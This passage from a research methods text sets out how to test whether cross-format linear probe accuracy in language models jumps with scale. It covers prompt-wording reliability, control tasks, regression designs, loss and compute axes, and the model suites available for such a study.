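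| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe in the first row sorts prompts by format. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal, academic tone while keeping their layout had almost no effect, so layout matters more than style.

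The apparent success in the second row is weak evidence that the model represents tests as such, because the conversational test items all come from one collection of dialogues and the probe saw other items from that collection in training. It could have learned to recognise the source. Training on several formats at once is also a weaker test of a shared code than transfer, as the toy example with two coordinates showed. A cross-format test would involve training a probe on the two groups in benchmark format and testing it on the two conversational groups.

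### Thirty-six wordings

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six introductions that describe a test and six that describe ordinary use, and put each before the same task texts so that only the wording varied. Pairing each test introduction with each ordinary-use introduction gives 36 directions per model, all meant to measure the same thing. Across the four Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

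The three wordings below share an introduction in which human supervisors monitor the session. They differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service that answers an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
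| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With the second wording, the score rises by 0.012 from 0.5B to 1.5B and by 0.077 from 1.5B to 3B. A researcher who used only this wording and stopped at 3B could report a jump in almost exactly the range that Yuan and Su propose.

The choice of test texts doesn't explain these results, although four points can give a high correlation by luck. Noël split the texts in half and computed each wording's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which implies a reliability of 0.874 for the full set, so the slopes are mostly a stable result of the wording.

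Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Most of the rest came from models responding differently to different wordings, so that one wording ranked the models in one order and another in a different order. Adding test texts can't fix this. Noël estimates the reliability of a comparison, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

$$R = \left(1 + \frac{a}{k} + \frac{b}{n} + \frac{c}{kn}\right)^{-1}$$

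where $k$ is the number of wordings and $n$ the number of blocks of texts. The other three values are variances divided by the variance between models: $a$ measures how much the models' differences depend on the wording, $b$ how much they depend on the test texts, and $c$ is what remains. With one wording and one block, the reliability is 0.018. Unlimited texts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

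Another problem was that the texts labelled as tests were multiple-choice questions, while the others were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also computed directions from scrambled labels, which made the directions meaningless. They still reached 70 to 116% of the scores that an earlier study had published for the same Qwen2.5 models.

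The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported may still be real. Noël could apply only one correction to it, subtracting the score expected from picking the best of many layers. This lowered the correlation with size only from 0.600 to 0.561. Whether that correlation is significant at the usual 5% level depends on the number of independent models, which is unclear. It must exceed 0.51 with 15 models, but 0.63 with ten. Checking the effect of wording would require running all the models again, including those with 70 billion parameters.

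Noël's main results also come from only four models in one family. When he repeated the design on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, the correlation was again positive for some wordings and negative for others. The models' share of the variance was larger in these families, at 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. The correlation was positive for 58% of wordings in Qwen2.5, 67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2, which would fit a weak upward trend that a single wording can easily hide. His experiments test the measurement and don't establish whether models represent being tested at all.

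### Choosing the models

TriForm's main weakness is that one family supplies the only small model. Noël's comparison of seven models from three families shows how misleading this can be. When he added SmolLM2, a family whose models all have fewer than 2 billion parameters, the share of variance assigned to family rose from about zero to 21.5%, and the estimated reliability of comparisons between families rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. He rejected this apparent improvement because SmolLM2 differed from the other families in size as well as origin.

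Families therefore need to overlap in size, especially around the proposed step. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* shows that this is feasible. It covers 25 models from five families, including all four sizes of GPT-2, and every family has a model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. However, it pools all the families when correlating results with size and does not adjust for the amount of training text. The share of grammar datasets on which a probe succeeded ranged from 13.4% in Pythia-14M to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, but these models also differ in family and amount of training text.

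Each family should have at least four or five sizes, because a gradual trend and an abrupt step look the same with only two points. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of how mathematical ability carries over between languages, arranges its models in a grid of families and sizes for this reason. The number of training tokens must also be known for every size, since it can differ within a family, as it does in Gemma 3 and Qwen2. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists what varied together in its reanalysis of four public training runs: family, size, training text, the order of that text, the spacing of the checkpoints and chance.

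A weak small model can make a trend look steep. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) found such cases by placing other developers' models on the same scale of training compute as its own reference models. GPT-2 XL may be another such case.

It also helps to compare model families whose sizes were all trained on the same text with families whose training differed between sizes. If an abrupt change appears at the same size in both, parameter count is a plausible cause. If it appears only in the families whose training differed, those differences are the more likely explanation.

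### Varying content, format and wording

Every concept should appear in every format, with several wordings in each. For example, modus ponens could appear in English as a short proof, a dialogue or a textbook paragraph, and in Python as a function, a loop or a set of assertions. With only one template per format, a difference between models may come from how well they handle that template.

Noël's formula gives an estimate of how many wordings a study needs to reach a reliability of 0.80, which researchers commonly treat as adequate. The estimate from his Qwen2.5 data is about nine, assuming real differences between models are as large as the published ones. The estimate from the OLMo-2 data is ten, without that assumption. Both estimates come from a different kind of probe, so a pilot study should re-estimate the number for cross-format probes.

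The test problems must also differ from the training problems, so that a probe can't succeed by matching numbers or topics, as it could in TriForm.

Researchers should publish a table of accuracies for every ordered pair of formats, because the average can hide where a model fails. *Linear representations of grammaticality*, for example, found that when probes moved from English to other languages, the share that succeeded barely fell in the Llama models but fell drastically in Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B. The table should also include within-format accuracies.

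### Using the same probe for every model

All models should be compared using the same numbers of labels, such as 54, 500 and 5,000, to show whether the gap between sizes closes as labels are added. The penalty on large weights should also be set by the same rule for every model. A single fixed penalty can affect some models more than others, which could be avoided by rescaling each model's hidden states to the same spread or by choosing the penalty on separate training data.

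The rule for choosing layers should be the same for all models and should not use the test scores. Researchers can probe the same five relative depths in every model, or pick the best layer using separate problems. They should be careful about drawing conclusions from which layer is best. When Noël resampled the data of a study that drew such conclusions, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median case and up to 83%, because many layers had nearly the same score.

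Researchers also need to keep small details of their code fixed and publish them. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published method, all consistent with its description. They differed in which layers and tokens they included, whether they shortened long prompts and how they encoded line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor in that analysis. At one point in the project, changing only the line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

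### Control tasks

A probe may be accurate because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could do well only by memorising words. The test measures selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

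| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The more complex probe gains 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the control, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The two linear probes matter more for comparing models. The first-layer probe is more accurate, but the second-layer probe is more selective. Two models of different sizes could likewise rank differently on accuracy and selectivity if one makes individual words easier to recognise.

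A cross-format control could put TriForm's 54 underlying problems into 18 random groups of three, with no two problems in a group sharing a concept, and keep the groups the same in every format. This is better than randomly renaming the 18 concepts, which would change nothing because the probe treats the names as arbitrary. A probe can transfer the random groups from English to Python only by recognising individual problems. If it scored 53% on the concepts and 45% on the random groups, most of its success on the concepts could come from recognising numbers and topics. When the test problems are new, the probe should score at chance on the random groups, and any higher score would reveal a leak between training and test data.

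Controls can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the second control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position. In a cross-format study, researchers could shuffle concept labels only among texts with the same last token.

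*Linear representations of grammaticality* tests probes just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, where there is not yet any ungrammaticality to detect. Their accuracy there differed from that of probes trained on shuffled labels by −2.6 to +1.7 points, so the study counts a probe as successful only if it is significantly better than the shuffled version and at least 5 points ahead. For modus ponens, the equivalent position would be before the second premise.

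*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to control tasks. Its own type of probe scored 74.5% on a random-label task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe was highly selective. The researchers argue that hidden states can contain what the control requires, such as which word is present, so a high control score partly reflects the model. A larger model might represent individual words more clearly, which would make its probe look less selective. Researchers comparing models of different sizes should therefore report both accuracies as well as the difference. Low selectivity leaves unclear what the probe used, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, but it does not prove that the probe failed.

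### Baselines without a trained model

Two baselines show how much transfer between formats is possible without anything a model learned. The first runs the same texts through a network with the same architecture but random weights. The network's hidden states still depend on the tokens, so a probe can use words, numbers and variable names that the formats share. The second trains a classifier on word counts in one format and tests it on another.

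Both controls need to be run for each pair of formats and each tokenizer. A transfer accuracy of 50% could be impressive for English and French but unremarkable for mathematical notation and the step-by-step layout, because they share symbols such as P and Q. Word counts would also reveal items that name their concept. Null calibration is the corresponding safeguard for CKA.

### A regression with a step

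With these data, a single regression can estimate the effects of family, size, training text and format together. Let $A_{ipw}$ be the accuracy of model $i$ on format pair $p$ with wording $w$. Then

$$\log\frac{A_{ipw}}{1-A_{ipw}} = \mu_{f(i)} + \gamma_p + \beta \log_2 N_i + \kappa \log_2 D_i + \delta\,[N_i \ge N^*] + u_i + v_w + z_{iw}$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which has no floor or ceiling. On the right, the family level $\mu$, the gain per doubling $\beta$ and the step $\delta$ have the same roles as in the earlier equation for TriForm's five models, and $N^*$ is the size at which the step occurs. The new terms include $\gamma_p$, the ease of the format pair, and $D_i$, the number of training tokens.

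The last three terms are random effects, which treat the models and wordings as samples from larger groups. The term $u_i$ covers whatever is peculiar to one trained model, including luck, and keeps the regression from counting repeated measurements of that model as new evidence about size. Thirty format pairs, ten wordings and 54 test problems give 16,200 predictions per model, but they all come from one training run. The term $v_w$ covers wordings that are easy or hard for every model, and $z_{iw}$ covers wordings that suit some models better than others. Noël's results suggest that leaving out $z_{iw}$ would be the most serious mistake, because it accounted for most of the variance.

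The total number of tokens is a crude measure of training. For the pair of English and French, the number of French tokens is probably more informative, and researchers can count them when developers publish their data. If every model in a family was trained on the same amount of text, that family can't be used to estimate the effect of $D$, because the family term absorbs it. Checkpoints from partway through training supply some variation in $D$, but they are imperfect substitutes for finished models because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run.

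To test for a step, researchers should fix its location, $N^*$, in advance. For Yuan and Su's claim, $N^*$ would lie between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. Researchers who instead try every gap between model sizes and keep the largest step will often find one by chance. They can correct for this by simulating many sets of results from a smooth curve, searching each set in the same way, and counting how often the largest step is at least as big as the one in the real results.

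If the true curve is S-shaped, a step will usually fit better than a straight line, even if nothing changes abruptly. The regression should therefore use a flexible smooth curve instead of $\beta \log_2 N$ to test whether the step still improves predictions for models left out of the fit. If only some formats depend on size, the step should have a separate value for each pair of formats.

### How large a step could such a study detect?

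Suppose each model's average accuracy has a standard error of 3 points, and the errors of different models are independent. The difference in accuracy between two models adjacent in size then has a standard error of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. If the trend is known exactly, this difference must be about 8.5 points away from the one the trend predicts to exceed two standard errors.

In practice, the trend has to be estimated from the same models as the step. The next table shows how large a step must be to exceed two standard errors. It assumes that each model in a family is twice the size of the previous one and that any step falls between the two middle sizes, or next to the middle size when the number of sizes is odd. The curved trend is a cubic, which can be S-shaped. The columns for four families assume that all four have the same sizes, trend and step.

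| Sizes per family | One family, straight trend | One family, curved trend | Four families, straight trend | Four families, curved trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.4 points | can't be tested | 6.7 points | can't be tested |
| 5 | 11.0 points | 16.7 points | 5.5 points | 8.4 points |
| 6 | 10.2 points | 15.9 points | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |
| 8 | 8.7 points | 12.4 points | 4.3 points | 6.2 points |

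With one model family of six sizes, a study could detect a step of 14.9 points, the excess in TriForm, if the underlying trend is straight, but not if it is curved. With four families of six sizes each, it could detect a step about half as large under either assumption.

Reducing the error to 3 points may require averaging over several wordings. Suppose the choice of test problems contributes 2 points of error, random variation in training 1 point, and the use of a single wording 6 points. The total is the square root of 4 + 1 + 36, or 6.4 points, so a step would have to reach 18 points to be detected, even with a known trend. Averaging over nine wordings reduces the wording error to 2 points and the total to 3.

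### Loss as the horizontal axis

Models can be ordered by pretraining loss, the next-token loss on the training text, as well as by parameter count. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese and tested them on 12 tasks throughout training. When they plotted task scores against loss, the results for all three sizes fell on the same curves. The results for another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and each trained separately on 33 to 500 billion tokens, mostly fell on those curves too.

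On eight tasks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and maths problems in both languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then started to climb. The threshold remained when the researchers used continuous scores for the exams.

A threshold in loss would show up as a threshold in size among models trained on equal amounts of text. Du and colleagues write the loss at a fixed number of tokens as

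$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that an unlimited number of parameters would leave, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ describe how fast the loss falls. Take invented values of 1.7 for $L_\infty$, 0.2 for $\alpha$ and 0.1 billion for $N_0$. The loss reaches 2.2 at 3.2 billion parameters. If longer training lowers the loss by 0.1 at every size, it reaches 2.2 at 1.3 billion. The same ability would thus appear at different sizes in two families, even though it always appeared at the same loss.

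Models of different sizes could be compared on cross-format probes at equal loss. For example, an early checkpoint of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model could have the same loss as the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model. If both had the same cross-format accuracy, size would probably matter only because it lowers the loss. If the larger model did better, size would have some further effect.

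Comparing models by loss assumes that the training text, tokenizer and architecture stay fixed, so GPT-2 XL's loss on WebText cannot be compared with Qwen2.5-3B's loss on Alibaba's corpus. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on one public text and adjusting for vocabulary. Researchers would also need a separate loss for each format, since a model can predict English well and Chinese badly. Even then, loss may not reflect changes that matter. In Pythia, the binding probe's accuracy jumped between the two consecutive model sizes where loss improved least.

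### General ability as the horizontal axis

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combine families without training any models. They collected scores on eight common benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Three underlying abilities captured about 97% of the variation in the scores, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within a family, the first ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The method has two main equations:

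$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

$S_m$ holds the abilities of model $m$, and $C_m$ is its training compute, roughly six times its parameter count times its number of training tokens. $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into ability. The second equation predicts the error $E_m$ on a new task from $S_m$ alone, using an S-shaped curve that all families share.

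Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and predicted the results of stronger ones. Several abilities that earlier work had called emergent followed a smooth S-shape. They point out that with only five models over a wide range of sizes, a steep but smooth curve can look like a discontinuity. TriForm has five models. Ruan and colleagues also found that 12 well-chosen models can replace the full set with little loss of accuracy.

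Plotting against compute instead of parameters can reverse which step between models looks steeper. GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-3B are one doubling apart in parameters but about 8.5 doublings apart in compute, even if OpenAI made ten passes over WebText. The 20-point gap between them is then 2.4 points per doubling of compute, less than half the 5.7 points per doubling between the two Qwen models.

This approach makes stronger assumptions than a comparison within one family. It assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they gain the same few abilities, and that these abilities determine the result being studied. Cross-format accuracy may not meet these assumptions. Only one of the eight benchmarks tests several languages directly, so two models with the same general ability could differ widely in Chinese. Researchers could check the assumptions by fitting the curve without one family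 and then using it to predict that family's accuracies.

Plotting cross-format accuracy against general ability can hide a jump that occurs with scale. If both jumped at 2 billion parameters, the plot could still be smooth. A plot against loss can hide a jump in the same way. Parameter count should therefore remain the main axis for claims about parameter count, with loss and ability used to explain what a jump consists of.

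### Which models are available?

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) notes that suites trained on identical text are scarce outside English, and had to train its own, Chinese-Pythia. The table lists open suites with several model sizes, along with each suite's sizes closest to the proposed step between 1.6 and 3 billion parameters.

| Suite | Sizes | Training text | Sizes nearest the step |
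|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | ten, 14M to 12B | the same 300 billion tokens at every size, English | 1.4B and 2.8B |
| LLM-jp | five, 150M to 3.7B | the same corpus at every size, English and Japanese | 1.8B and 3.7B |
| Chinese-Pythia | five, 14M to 1.4B | the same 30 billion tokens at every size, Chinese | 1.4B, none above |
| open-sci-ref | four, 130M to 1.7B | nine corpora, each model trained on 50 billion to 1 trillion tokens | 1.7B, none above |
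| OLMo-2 | four, 1B to 32B | open to inspection, about 90% English | 1B and 7B |
| Qwen2.5 | seven, 0.5B to 72B | multilingual, shares not stated | 1.5B and 3B |
| Gemma 3 | five, 270M to 27B | different numbers of tokens at different sizes | 1B and 4B |

Pythia offers the best control over size, with public data, checkpoints and model sizes close to both ends of the step. Van der Wal and colleagues add repeated training runs, but only for models of up to 410 million parameters. Pythia's training text is English, so researchers cannot use it to test Chinese or French fairly. They could use it to test prose against code and notation once they have counted how much of each is in the training data.

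LLM-jp is best suited to comparing two natural languages, since even its small models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in each. The largest Chinese-Pythia and open-sci-ref models are just below the size of the proposed step. Researchers can use both suites to measure the slope leading up to the step, which TriForm doesn't cover, and can use open-sci-ref to test how that slope depends on the training text.

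Qwen2.5 allows the most direct check of Yuan and Su's claim, because it has models on both sides of the claimed jump. A smooth trend across these sizes would be strong evidence against a jump at that point. A jump would be harder to interpret without knowing exactly what data each model was trained on. The test could be repeated on Qwen3, which has six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families also have several sizes, but each model's training token count must be known before the model can be included in the regression.

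OLMo-2 has no model between 1 and 7 billion parameters, so it can't locate a step near 2 billion. It is more useful for studying changes during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints taken about every 20 billion tokens from nine models, including three OLMo-2 sizes. It also includes two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber, which was trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal, which was trained on more code. Comparing English-to-Python transfer in these two would vary the data at a fixed size. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* points to two more model families with inspectable data, EuroLLM, with only about 50% English text, and Apertus, with about 40%.

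Training new models for a comparison is practical if they are small. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) trains 18 small models, using three architectures and six random seeds, with the same text in the same order for each architecture. Each run lasts 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Such runs can separate the effects of random seed from those of architecture, but they are too short to settle what happens at 3 billion parameters.

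None of these suites combines identical training text, sizes on both sides of the step and all six of TriForm's formats. Using several together would cover most of the gaps. The seven Qwen2.5 models, the six largest Pythia models, the five LLM-jp models and the four GPT-2 models total 22, and each family has at least one model with 1.4 to 1.8 billion parameters. Probing them requires no new training. Noël ran his first ten models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, in about six hours on a single consumer graphics card.
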